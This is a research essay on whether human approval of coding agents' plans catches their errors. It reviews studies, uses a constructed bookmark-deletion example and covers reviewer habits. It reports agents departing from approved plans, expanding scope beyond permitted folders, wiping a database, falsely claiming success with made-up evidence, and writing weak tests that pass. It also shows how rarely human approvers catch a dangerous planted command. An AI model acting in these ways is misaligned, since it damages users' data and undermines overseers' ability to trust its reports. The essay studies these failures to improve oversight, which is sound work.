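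The links between review measures and later defects changed from one release to the next and depended on which measures Krutauz and colleagues kept in the statistical model. Models with no review measures fitted the defect data as well or better. The best predictors of later defects were the number of earlier defects, the size of the component and who had worked on it.

Krutauz and colleagues also mapped how the measures depended on one another and found only indirect connections between review and defects. For example, changes that nobody had discussed tended to be in files with many earlier defects, and those files went on to have more defects.

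These results are consistent with reviewers catching some errors. Chrome's developers have to review every change, so Krutauz and colleagues could not compare reviewed with unreviewed code. Another limitation is that they measured how much activity a review involved, which may have little to do with how well anyone understood the code. Similarly, a manager who checks how many people approved a plan, or how long they discussed it, may learn little about the errors still in it.

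### How far a plan resembles a design document

An agent's plan can be similar in detail to one of Fagan's designs. Dex Horthy's 200 lines of plan for 2,000 lines of code are a ratio of one to ten, the coarse end of Fagan's range. Fagan also reported successful inspections of designs written in English prose, so ordinary language is not an obstacle in itself. But his inspectors followed every branch of the logic, and a plan as short as the Karakeep example does not include those branches.

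Agents, like people, make some of their mistakes only while coding, but Vallespir and Nichols's proportions may not apply to them. An agent may make fewer coding slips than a person on a training course, or it may make more because its plan leaves more to decide during coding.

The detection rates are a poor guide to plan approval, mainly because design reviewers spend much more time than people approving plans. At 200 lines an hour, reviewing the design for a 2,000-line change takes ten hours. Someone who reads the agent's plan for such a change in ten minutes is going 60 times as fast. The rates of a half to two thirds also come from people who had a checklist and had written the design themselves. A quick reading of somebody else's plan would probably catch less.

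Fagan's teams also had several ways of noticing that they had misunderstood a design. The designer was in the room, and the programmer had to explain the design to the others before writing any code. With an agent, the model that wrote the plan usually also writes the code, and the person who approves the plan may be the only human who reads it. That person can ask the agent questions, but has to know what to ask. A team could partly compensate by keeping a list of mistakes found in earlier plans, as Fagan's inspectors did, and updating it when the model changes.

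Plan reviewers often wrote the request, so they can tell when the agent has misunderstood it. The older studies do not measure this advantage. Vallespir and Nichols recorded no mistakes in requirements, so their figures do not show how often people would catch a plan for the wrong feature. Catching such plans may be what plan reviewers do best.

Agents start coding almost as soon as a plan is approved. Before coding began, Fagan's designers corrected their work, the moderator checked the corrections, and a heavily revised design went through a second inspection. Programmers could then notice remaining problems as they wrote the code. In Vallespir and Nichols's records, they found about 10 per cent of the design mistakes this way. An agent can also notice such a problem while coding, but it may decide what to do without asking, as in the Karakeep search example.

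It therefore matters whether people who read an agent's diff are as poor at finding design mistakes as the engineers on the course, who were looking at their own work for the second time. Someone reading an agent's code for the first time may do better, but if they have already approved the plan, they may check only that the code matches it and not whether the plan was right.

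## Which agent errors a plan shows and which appear only later

Like the programmers in Vallespir and Nichols's records, agents make mistakes at different stages. An agent can write a mistake into the plan, base the plan on a wrong belief it never mentions, write faulty code for a sound step, or depart from the plan. A person who approves plans is likely to see only some of these mistakes.

### Four classes of error

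A reviewer can see errors in the plan's text before approving it. Suppose an agent misunderstands "Recoverable Delete" and plans nightly backups from which an administrator can restore a lost bookmark. That plan has the wrong goal, because the ticket specifies a Trash that users operate themselves. Another plan might have the right goal but omit a step, such as hiding trashed bookmarks from search, or include an unwanted component, such as a setting for the cleanup interval, which the ticket rules out.

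The unwanted setting is easier to spot than the missing step because a reader can compare a line of the plan with a line of the ticket. A missing step has no line in the plan, so the reader has to remember that search exists or check the ticket's requirements one by one.

A false premise is a wrong belief that the plan depends on but does not mention. The constructed Karakeep plan says that restoring a bookmark leaves its tags alone. Suppose the app runs a nightly job that deletes any tag with no visible bookmarks. A user moves the only bookmark tagged "recipes" to Trash, and that night the job deletes the tag. When the user restores the bookmark a week later, the tag is gone. The plan is sensible and the restoration code follows it exactly, but the agent assumed that nothing else in the app would change the tags. A reader could object only if they knew about the nightly job or thought to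 ask what else changes tags.

Coding errors arise when the agent turns a correct step into code. Three different ones could follow from the Karakeep plan:

- The agent writes a new query for the tag view and forgets the condition `isNull(bookmarks.deletedAt)`. Deleted bookmarks then reappear under their tags.
- The cleanup code first makes a list of bookmarks that have been in Trash for more than 30 days, then erases them one at a time. If a user restores a bookmark after the code has made the list but before it reaches that bookmark, the cleanup erases something the user has just rescued. This is a race condition.
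- The plan promises a test of restoration, and the agent writes one that checks only whether the deletion date is empty again. The test passes even if the bookmark has lost its tags.

Nobody could find these errors by reading "erase bookmarks after 30 days in Trash" or "write tests", because both instructions are correct.

An agent departs from the plan when it skips a step or does something else instead. For example, it might have trouble with the Undo message, leave it out and finish the rest. The diff then looks complete to anyone who does not have the plan beside it.

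A coding error and a departure from the plan can produce the same fault. If deleted bookmarks appear in the tag view, the agent may have written a bad query, which a reviewer can find in the diff. It may instead have never changed the tag view, an omission that is easier to notice with the plan at hand.

| Class | Karakeep example | What a reader needs in order to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the plan's text | Backups instead of a Trash | The plan and the ticket |
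| | No step for search | The plan and a full list of the ticket's requirements |
| | A setting for the cleanup interval | The plan and the ticket's exclusions |
| False premise | A nightly job deletes unused tags | Knowledge of the rest of the app, or the agent's evidence for what it assumes |
| Coding error | A query without the deletion condition | The diff, or a test that opens the tag view after a deletion |
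| | Cleanup erases a bookmark during restoration | The diff, and some thought about what else may happen at the same moment |
| | A test that checks only the date | The code of the test as well as its result |
| Departure | No Undo message | The approved plan and the diff, side by side |

A plan also shows more of the agent's decisions when it is more detailed. If the Karakeep plan had required cleanup to erase all expired bookmarks in a single database command, a reader could have judged that decision, and the agent would have been less likely to write the race condition. But detail makes a plan longer, and Dex Horthy's team found that even thousand-line plans did not settle everything.

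### Editing the plan and supervising the work

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared people who could correct an AI agent's plan with people who could correct its actions. The researchers recruited 347 people through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and analysed results from 248 after excluding those who failed an attention check and four who produced unusually many poor plans. Each participant worked with an AI assistant on six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, repaying a credit card, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo and acted in a simulated environment.

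For each task, the assistant had a numbered plan and turned each main step into a single action, such as a payment or a booking. He and colleagues chose the tasks so that three plans were flawed and three were correct. The flawed plans had different faults in their text:

- The currency plan put two transactions into one step.
- The credit card plan lacked a step to look up the full card number, of which the user had given only the last five digits.
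- The repair plan had an extra step at the end, for which the assistant had no suitable tool. When it ran unsupervised, it submitted the repair request twice.

The experiment had a two-by-two design, with 60 to 64 people in each of the four groups. About half of the participants could edit the plan by changing, adding, deleting or splitting steps, and the rest had to accept it. Independently of this, about half supervised the execution. They could approve each action, give the assistant feedback, or choose a different action themselves. For the rest, the assistant carried out the plan alone. Participants earned a small bonus for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

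The percentages of correct results for three of the tasks show the difference between the two kinds of supervision:

| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Plan only | Plan and execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both trades in one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Participants who could edit the plan needed only to split the step in two, and the tutorial had taught them about this limit. About a tenth of them got the correct result. Participants who supervised only the execution never did, because they could correct an action but not add a missing one.

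The trip to Japan had the opposite problem. The plan was correct, but when the assistant received several itineraries, it tended to choose one that did not match the user's request. Editing the plan did not help, but supervising the execution raised the success rate from 6 to 23 per cent because people could reject the assistant's choice.

The plan for the trip also included a step in which the assistant would ask the user to choose a route. When the assistant worked alone, it chose the route itself, which was arguably a departure from the plan as well as a badly executed step. Either way, approving the plan would not have revealed the error.

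Most people did not use their chance to intervene. Nearly nine in ten of those who could edit the currency plan still got the wrong result, and fewer than a quarter of the supervised trips came out right. Reviewers can miss even a visible error, for reasons of attention and trust.

The alarm plan was correct from the start, but participants who could edit it often made it worse. Across all six tasks, the four groups got between 47 and 56 per cent of the results right. Neither involvement in planning nor involvement in execution gave a consistent advantage, though He and colleagues found that involvement in execution helped more consistently.

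### Good plans with bad results

He and colleagues also examined the 717 runs whose final plan received the top rating, meaning it covered every requirement and gave all the necessary details. The result was still wrong in 235 of them, about a third.

In 48.9 per cent of these failures, the assistant chose the right action but got a parameter wrong. A parameter is a detail the action needs, such as an amount, a date or an itinerary number. A coding agent might similarly write the right query with the wrong condition. In another 48.5 per cent, the assistant failed at some step to produce an action the software could carry out. It chose the wrong action in only 2.6 per cent.

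Judging by the success rates for the individual tasks, more than four in five of these failures came from the trip to Japan, so a third is not a general failure rate for good plans. With nobody involved, the assistant got the alarms right 95 per cent of the time and the flights 98 per cent. The trip was harder because the assistant had to choose among options that did not exist when it wrote the plan. Coding agents face such choices whenever they find something unexpected in the code.

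After seeing or editing each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to give a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the person trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted any other plan. For the three tasks with flawed plans, 3 to 27 per cent of answers were correct, depending on the task and the group, compared with 75 to 97 per cent for the other three tasks. Most people trusted whatever plan they had, and letting them edit it did not improve their judgement. The flawed plans were also for the tasks that people in a pilot study considered riskiest, which might have made participants more suspicious.

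This scoring is a little harsh, because it counted anybody who trusted the credit card plan as wrong. That plan lacked a step, but the assistant working alone still got the right result in 78 per cent of runs. The currency plan is a fairer test, because it never worked unless somebody repaired it. In the two groups that could not edit it, 80 and 89 per cent of people trusted it.

GPT-3.5-turbo is long out of date, and a current agent would have little trouble carrying out two transactions from one step, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The difference between the currency task and the trip does not depend on the model, because a person can edit a plan to correct its mistakes but not to correct a choice the agent has yet to make.

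### Beliefs that the plan does not mention

False premises are harder to classify than the faults in this experiment because they exist before approval but may leave no trace in the plan. In interviews with ten software practitioners, Felder and colleagues found that participants often checked whether the agent had understood their request rather than whether its proposal would work. Participants found it especially difficult to judge whether a proposal would work in code they did not know.

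One practitioner described a plan that relied on a connection to another piece of software. A network restriction made the connection impossible, but the restriction was documented only deep in another team's wiki. Another practitioner said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". An agent cannot discover such constraints by reading the codebase, and a reviewer will miss them too unless they know the right colleague. If Karakeep's operator had promised its users to erase deleted data within a week, the 30-day Trash would break that promise, and neither the plan nor the code would show the conflict.

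Felder and colleagues built a planning tool that makes the agent list its important assumptions and the support for each. An assumption may rest on code the agent has read, a named outside source, a check the agent will make later, or nothing. A reader can then concentrate on the weakly supported ones. The agent also rereads its finished draft for assumptions it used but didn't state. This could reveal the belief that nothing else deletes tags, but an agent may overlook its own assumption a second time.

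False premises seem to cause many of the failures of coding agents. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The runs came from combining seven models with three sets of agent software. For each failed run, an AI model drafted an explanation of what had gone wrong, and two people independently checked it against the full record. The aim was to find the decisive error, the one that determined the eventual failure.

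The most common cause, at 30.7 per cent, was that the agent acted on a false premise about the task or its surroundings, which it had not verified. Lack of knowledge about the subject or the tools caused 24.0 per cent. In 14.9 per cent the agent ignored or forgot a requirement stated in the task, and in 8.8 per cent it chose a reasonable approach but failed to carry it out correctly.

In one run, an agent tried to move into a project's folder at its second step, but the command failed without an error message. The agent assumed it was in the right place and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The mistake appeared only at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work in the project's history and got an error saying there was no project there.

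Such delays were common. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7 of a typical 27, but the first visible sign of trouble typically came at about step 16. In between, the agent kept building on the mistake.

These agents did not stop for plan approval, so the early timing does not prove that a reviewer could have seen the errors in a plan. An agent that misreads the codebase while exploring it would probably carry that mistake into its plan. But the failed move into the folder happened during the work, and no plan would include it. Even when a false premise shapes the plan, a reader sees what the agent decided, not the command output it misread.

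Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another AI model could recognise failures from incomplete records of the runs. The model recognised 15 per cent of the failures that came from false premises when it knew only the task's name, and 32 per cent when it also had the task's main requirements. A person who wrote the ticket has a similar advantage over a reviewer who has never seen it. But the model rarely recognised any failure while the run could still be saved.

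The runs date from 2025 onwards, and the combinations of model and software solved only 19 to 45 per cent of the tasks. Newer agents do much better and may fail for other reasons. In all 21 combinations, however, the most common kind of decisive error was one the agent could have avoided with information it already had or could easily have checked. This kind includes false premises and forgotten requirements, which better knowledge of programming alone would not prevent.

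### Tests that pass too easily

A reviewer approves a plan line like "Write tests for deletion, restoration and cleanup" without much thought, but an agent can follow it exactly and still write tests that prove very little.

One way this happens is through mocks. A mock is a stand-in for a part of the software that a test would otherwise have to use, such as a database or a web service. Programmers use mocks to make tests fast and repeatable, but the test then shows only that the code works with the stand-in. For Karakeep, an agent might write a test that deletes a bookmark and then searches for it with a mock search engine that it has set to return an empty list. The test would pass even if the real search still found the bookmark.

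Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, looked for mocks in 1.25 million commits from 2025. A commit is a set of changes that a programmer or an agent saves to a project's history. The commits came from 2,168 projects that contained configuration files for coding agents. Hora and Robbes identified the agents' commits by the names of authors and co-authors. Agents added or changed tests in 23 per cent of their commits, compared with 13 per cent for everyone else. When agents worked on tests, they added mocks 36 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for everyone else.

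The difference is smaller when agents and other authors work on the same project. In the 179 projects with at least 50 commits by agents, the typical rates were 36 per cent for agents and 28 per cent for other authors, which Hora and Robbes classify as a small effect. In 282 projects with fewer agent commits, the rates were 27 and 24 per cent, which they classify as negligible. Part of the overall gap may therefore come from the kinds of projects in which agents do most of their testing. The comparison group may also include AI-written code, since people do not always credit an agent as co-author.

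Hora and Robbes found that agents use more mocks, but they did not measure how many faults the tests missed, so their numbers don't establish that agents use too many. A mock is often the right choice, and somebody has to open the test to find out whether it is. Approving the plan can't settle this, because the plan shows only that a test will exist, and the test report adds only that it passed. Both can be true of the Karakeep search test whether or not mocking was the right choice there.

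A reviewer can make the choice visible earlier by adding a condition to the plan, such as requiring the search test to use a real search index. Hora and Robbes recommend putting general advice about mocks in the file of standing instructions that an agent reads when it starts work. Whoever reviews the diff still has to check whether the agent followed the condition or the advice.

### How common the different errors are

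Users' complaints give some idea of what goes wrong when people hand work to agents. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) studies delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user did not expect or want. It uses a collection of 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026.

The researchers first selected 120 posts that described such failures and sorted them into categories. An AI model then searched larger samples for categories they had missed, and the researchers decided which of its suggestions to keep. This produced a taxonomy of 23 kinds of failure. A model then labelled the whole collection and found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

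To check the labels, two of the researchers read 95 posts without knowing how the model had labelled them. On average across the categories, 95 per cent of the model's labels were correct, but it found only 66 per cent of the failures the researchers found.

Six of the categories bear directly on plan approval. The examples in this table come from users' posts or from short scenarios that Mittal and colleagues based on them:

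| Failure | Share of reports | Example | Could a reader of the plan see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | 13.0% | The user asks for two small fixes and nothing else, and the agent rewrites large parts of the project | Only if the plan already breaks the instruction |
| Execution deviation | 11.5% | The plan includes a cleanup tool for later use, and the agent empties the whole database | No |
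| Execution misrepresentation | 10.3% | The agent reports that it updated a file, but the file is unchanged | No |
| Unsanctioned scope expansion | 7.5% | The agent changes files outside the folder it was supposed to stay in | Only if the plan includes the extra work |
| Planning failure | 1.8% | The agent proposes a new email service although the project has one | Yes, if the reader knows about the existing service |
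| Environment adaptation failure | 0.5% | A payment service starts refusing requests, and the agent edits the refund records by hand | No, because the plan was sound at first |

On these figures, users complain about broken instructions seven times as often as about bad plans, and about execution deviations six times as often as about bad plans. Execution deviation is close to what this section has called a departure, but it also includes skipping a step that the user took for granted, even if there was no written plan. Measuring how often agents depart from plans they have been given would therefore require direct study.

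Misrepresentation is a particular problem for anyone who approves a plan and then reads only the agent's final summary. If the agent left out the Undo message but reported every step complete, both the plan and the summary would look fine. Zhao and colleagues found false claims of success, backed by made-up evidence, in 26 per cent of their failed runs.

Mittal and colleagues deliberately excluded cases in which the agent was not capable enough, such as failing to solve a programming problem, so their figures leave out most ordinary coding errors. The 1.8 per cent figure for planning errors is therefore not the share of all agents' errors that are in their plans. The largest category, at 15.4 per cent, consists of agents that kept running without getting anywhere, which may be unrelated to either the plan or the code.

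Users probably also report fewer planning errors than they encounter. People are more likely to post about something dramatic or infuriating, such as losing a database, than about a bad plan they rejected. And users who never ask for a plan, or never read it, won't notice a bad plan to report.

Planning errors are also hard to recognise afterwards. *TrajAudit* (2026) presents a tool that searches the record of a failed run for the earliest decisive error. The tool found the right step in only 19 to 26 per cent of cases when the error was in the first fifth of the run, compared with 54 to 57 per cent when it was around the middle. In some of the runs it misdiagnosed, the agent had misunderstood the problem while planning, before changing any code, and the tool often picked a later step where the consequences first became visible. A user who sees only the broken result could easily make the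 same mistake and report a coding error when the error was in the plan.

A second study by Mittal and colleagues confirms that complaints are a poor guide to frequency. They asked 73 experienced users to describe a time when an agent had let them down, then showed each of them scenarios for five kinds of failure and asked which they had experienced. Before seeing the scenarios, only about half described a specific delegation failure. Nobody mentioned an agent that was too flattering or apologetic, yet 13 of the 16 people who read about this failure said they had experienced it. Across the 23 categories, how often people had experienced a failure did not correlate with how common it was on Reddit. Users also expected the more serious failures to be harder to notice.

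The group of categories that includes broken instructions, execution deviations and planning failures fell from 31 to 21 per cent of reports over the 18 months. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models may have become better at following instructions, so people give them larger tasks and run into different problems.

Planning errors make up a larger share in records of the agents' work. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) sorts critical errors by phase of work. On SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, 57.1 per cent were reasoning errors, 15.6 per cent planning errors, 14.3 per cent verification errors and 13.0 per cent faulty actions. On a benchmark where agents use tools for other kinds of work, 14.8 per cent were planning errors.

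The share that a plan reviewer could see may be higher than 15.6 per cent. The most common critical error on SWE-Bench Pro, at 40.7 per cent, was choosing the wrong way to implement something, which *TRAJDEBUG* classes as a reasoning error. An agent that has to submit a plan makes some of these choices in writing before it starts. For instance, the Karakeep plan would include a decision to move deleted bookmarks into a separate table, and a reviewer could object to it. But the plan would not say how to handle the search engine's own copies if the agent discovered them only after approval.

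## Why reviewers approve plans that contain errors

Most people in He and colleagues' experiment trusted a currency plan that could not work, although its fault was visible. Many professional developers also read plans quickly and accept some they do not understand, even though they have more reason to read carefully because they have to work with the result.

### Quick readings and postponed checks

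Before building their planning tool, Felder and colleagues asked ten software practitioners how they reviewed agents' plans. Six described skimming, limiting their time or simply passing through the review. One spent less than five minutes on a plan, and another would read at most one page before accepting. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, including four of the six quick readers.

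Often they accepted such plans because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. The practitioner who gave a plan less than five minutes went through the resulting code line by line. Another barely reviewed the finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". Either habit is defensible if the same person does the other check properly. But if one colleague skims the plan because someone else will review the code, and that reviewer skims the code because the plan was approved, nobody has read either carefully.

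Postponing the check can also waste time. One practitioner skipped a section of a plan and later estimated that reading it would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. If careful reading adds ten minutes per plan, it has to prevent a loss of this size in one of every three plans to make up for the time it takes. Skimming may therefore be reasonable, at least when mistakes are easy to fix.

Some reviewers also approve plans out of habit. One practitioner had seen so many requests for confirmation that they no longer discussed the plan and just answered "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

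Closer reading would not have caught every problem, because some of the constraints that could make a plan fail were known only to a colleague. One practitioner named "whether the right context was set" as their main blind spot. Felder and colleagues recruited their ten interviewees through their own professional networks, so the interviews show that these habits exist but not how common they are.

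### What an approval rate can show

Companies that offer plan approval can easily count how often users approve plans. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) reports this count for HULA, a coding agent that the software company Atlassian built into its task tracker, Jira. HULA proposes which files to change and what to change in each. An engineer can edit this plan, ask for a new one or approve it, and HULA writes code only after approval.

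Over two months in 2024, HULA produced plans for 527 tasks, and engineers approved 433 of the plans, or 82 per cent. It then generated code for 376 tasks. Engineers opened pull requests for 95 of these and merged 56.

The engineers were less positive about the plans than the approval rate implies. When Takerngsaksiri and colleagues surveyed 109 of them, only 41 per cent agreed that the planned changes matched the task description, and 36 per cent agreed that the changes matched how they would have done the work themselves. These are percentages of people, not plans, so they do not show how many of the 433 approved plans were bad. They do suggest that engineers often approved a plan without being convinced it was right.

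Approving was also the only way to see what code HULA would write, and it didn't commit the engineer to anything. Some engineers may have approved a doubtful plan out of curiosity. Others may have approved a bad plan only after correcting it, and the figure counts those approvals too. The other 18 per cent includes engineers who stopped using HULA at that point.

Even without these complications, an approval rate cannot separate good plans from inattentive reviewers. Let *p* be the share of plans with a serious error, *s* the share of sound plans that reviewers approve, and *m* the share of flawed plans that they approve. The approval rate is then

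*A* = (1 − *p*) × *s* + *p* × *m*

A company that counts approvals knows *A* but none of the other three. Two imaginary teams show how much this matters:

| | Flawed plans (*p*) | Sound plans approved (*s*) | Flawed plans approved (*m*) | Approval rate (*A*) | Flawed plans approved, per 100 plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful team | 18% | 100% | 0% | 82% | 0 |
| Inattentive team | 50% | 82% | 82% | 82% | 41 |

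The inattentive team approves flawed plans as often as sound ones. To tell the teams apart, someone has to know which plans were flawed, for example by planting errors in some of them.

Without planted errors, a high approval rate for permission prompts doesn't show that users are inattentive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so an attentive user would approve nearly all of them too.

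Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, so *m*, in the notation above, was about 86 per cent.

The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fatigue, though people who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain part of the decline. The testers had no work of their own at stake and may have been less careful than a developer with a real database to lose. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most prompts with its classifier, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still,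 a detection rate this low is hard to explain by the artificial setting alone.

People seem to treat plans differently from permission requests. According to the same article, Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. Plans appear far less often than permission prompts, and rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for changes. The 39 per cent figure is good evidence that many users don't approve plans automatically, but it doesn't show how many errors they find or how many approved plans are flawed. Somebody may reject a plan because they have changed their mind about the feature, and one task can produce several rejections before the user approves a plan.

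Survey evidence also suggests that developers want to stay involved in planning. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents how independently they let agents work on 11 activities. The share who gave agents high autonomy was lowest for planning, at 34 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for testing.

People who review an agent's code carefully are not necessarily careful when they approve its actions. About half of the respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a destructive command or reading a file of passwords, without looking closely. So did 67 per cent of the other respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

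Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The figures are self-reported and concern actions rather than plans. Still, they give a team little reason to expect that hearing about such problems will make its plan reviewers read more closely.

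### Plans that people like

A reviewer who does read the plan may judge it by the wrong features. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find (2025)* compared the plans people prefer with the plans that help them. In it, 126 people used step-by-step plans written by AI models to answer 300 multi-step questions. The researchers collected 5,584 plan comparisons and recorded whether people reached the right answer in 4,388 attempts.

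People did about as well with plans they disliked as with plans they preferred. They tended to prefer plans that were short or closely resembled the question, but neither feature predicted whether a plan would help.

Coding agents' plans often have both features. Ronacher found that Claude Code was instructed to write a plan that a person could scan quickly. An agent can also easily repeat the ticket's wording. A Karakeep plan that went through the ticket's requirements one by one would look faithful and complete, but it could still depend on the false belief that nothing else in the app deletes tags.

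The participants carried out the plans themselves, whereas a developer approves a plan that an agent will carry out. A developer may also know the codebase well enough not to be misled by the plan's wording. Still, the result is a reason to distrust a reviewer's general impression of a plan and to look for questions that direct attention to its substance.

### Making reviewers question a plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such questions. Both are cognitive forcing functions, which make people stop and think before continuing. In medicine, for example, a doctor may have to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

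The experiment had 214 participants, who each completed five writing tasks with an AI assistant. The assistant showed a plan, then a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained one planted error each:

- For an analysis of product reviews, one step was wrong.
- For a reorganisation of city council minutes, a necessary step was missing.
- For a summary of a news article, the plan included irrelevant steps.

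The plans for a library notice and a persuasive essay had no planted errors. Every draft followed its plan, so an error in the plan also affected the draft.

Participants first rated how ready the plan and draft were for use. What happened next depended on their group:

- The 45 people in the assumption group chose a step and said what the AI must have assumed about the task to include it. They could pick from suggested answers or write their own.
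- The 50 people in the what-if group chose the step they considered most critical and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- Another 59 people answered the assumption question and then the what-if question.
- The remaining 60 clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then rated the plan and draft again and wrote feedback, with a possible bonus for doing it well. The researchers compared this feedback with the list of planted errors. They counted it as overreliance when someone accepted work that contained an error.

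For the Karakeep plan, a reviewer in the assumption group might choose the step that leaves tags alone during restoration. When asked what this step assumes, they might realise that the tags have to survive until restoration. With the what-if question, they would instead imagine that restoration had failed, and might find the same problem or an unrelated one.

The assumption group had the lowest rate of overreliance and the what-if group the highest, and the difference between them was statistically significant. No other difference in overreliance was significant, including the difference between each question and no question. The experiment therefore does not show whether the assumption question reduced overreliance, the what-if question increased it, or both. The groups were small enough that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

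Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless say in summary that the assumption question "most effectively reduced overreliance". The direct comparisons do not establish that it reduced overreliance compared with ordinary plan review, though a reader would naturally take the phrase to mean that.

A further analysis makes the result harder to interpret. It estimated how often each group correctly recognised that an error was present or absent, after allowing for differences between tasks and participants. Its ranking is the exact reverse of the one from the unadjusted data:

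| Group | Rank by unadjusted accuracy | Accuracy in the adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption question | 1 (best) | 33% |
| Both questions | 2 | 42% |
| No question | 3 | 52% |
| What-if question | 4 (worst) | 58% |

In the adjusted model, the assumption group's odds of a correct answer were less than half those of the group that had no question (odds ratio 0.45). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Taken at face value, this result means the question made people much worse at judging the work.

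The most likely explanation is that right and wrong answers were swapped in the model. Participants' unadjusted accuracy was lower on the three tasks with planted errors, but the model's estimates are higher for those tasks, so the results are reversed for the tasks as well as the groups. At one point the paper also describes the assumption group's low figure as a reduced likelihood of "incorrectly detecting" errors, which makes sense only if the model measured mistakes. If so, the question would have cut wrong answers from 52 to 33 per cent, a stronger result in its favour than the unadjusted comparisons give.

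Ghosh and colleagues do not mention such a reversal, and elsewhere they present the group's low accuracy as a key finding. They also report two incompatible *p*-values for the comparison with no question. One is 0.002, which would make chance an unlikely explanation, and the other is 0.33, which would make it a plausible one. The second test corrects for comparing several pairs of groups, but with six pairs even a strict correction would raise 0.002 only to about 0.012. Until somebody reanalyses the data, the safest conclusion is that the assumption question led to less overreliance than the what-if question. It remains unclear whether the assumption question is better than no question.

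Participants' opinions of the questions did not reliably reflect how well the questions worked. They rated the two questions together as significantly more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. They also found the combination more mentally demanding than the assumption question alone.

The experiment cannot show which kinds of error are easiest to miss, because each kind appeared in only one task and the tasks also differed in subject, length and difficulty. If more people overlooked the missing step in the council minutes than the irrelevant steps in the news summary, the reason may be that the minutes were harder to check.

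Participants could also see the finished draft, which someone approving a coding agent's plan cannot. Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 other people do some of the same tasks while thinking aloud. Five concentrated mainly on the draft, four started with the plan, and three used the plan only for reference. The questions made people inspect steps they had passed over. One participant had skimmed the draft and did not know how to begin checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to one step and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information it did not have. A coding agent's plan can contain the same kind of false premise, but one person's success does not show how often the question would reveal it.

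### Telling reviewers what to look for

The questions in this experiment could apply to any plan. A more direct approach is to tell reviewers what kind of fault to look for. In code review, this can greatly increase detection.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) had 150 people review a code change with two security flaws. The flaws were an error message that revealed sensitive information and an unsafe encryption method. Most participants had at least three years of professional experience, and about two thirds reviewed code every day.

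The researchers told all participants to take the review seriously. Some also received a short instruction that defined a vulnerability and mentioned that the researchers were interested in security problems. These participants were eight times as likely as the others to detect the flaws.

Two more groups received the same instruction and a security checklist. One checklist came from a widely used guide by OWASP, a foundation that promotes software security. The researchers tailored the other, shorter one to the code and its flaws. Participants had to work through every item, and the software warned them if they left any unanswered. Neither checklist significantly improved on the instruction alone.

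It seems many reviewers could recognise the flaws but were not thinking about security. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, many developers missed a common vulnerability in their first review, but a good number of them found it once they knew the code contained one.

*First Come First Served (2022)* describes an experiment in which reviewers saw a colleague's comment about one bug in the code. The comment did not make them focus on similar bugs at the expense of other kinds. Showing reviewers one bug apparently directs their attention less than asking them to look for that kind of bug.

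Checklists have a mixed record. Braz and colleagues cite one experiment in which students with a checklist found more problems and raised fewer false alarms, and another, also with students, that found no significant difference. Two experiments on software requirements documents, which are closer to an agent's plan than code is, also found no significant difference in the number of defects detected.

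Part of the reason may be that reviews differ in difficulty. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review (2024)*, a survey of the research, concludes that checklists help with complex reviews but may make people worse at simple ones. In *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* (2022), Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues compared reviews done with no guidance, a simple checklist, or a checklist that guided people through the work. According to the research magazine Horizons, the simple checklist gave better results on complex changes, while the guided one limited people's own ways of working. The participants had little experience reviewing code, so the result may not apply to experts.

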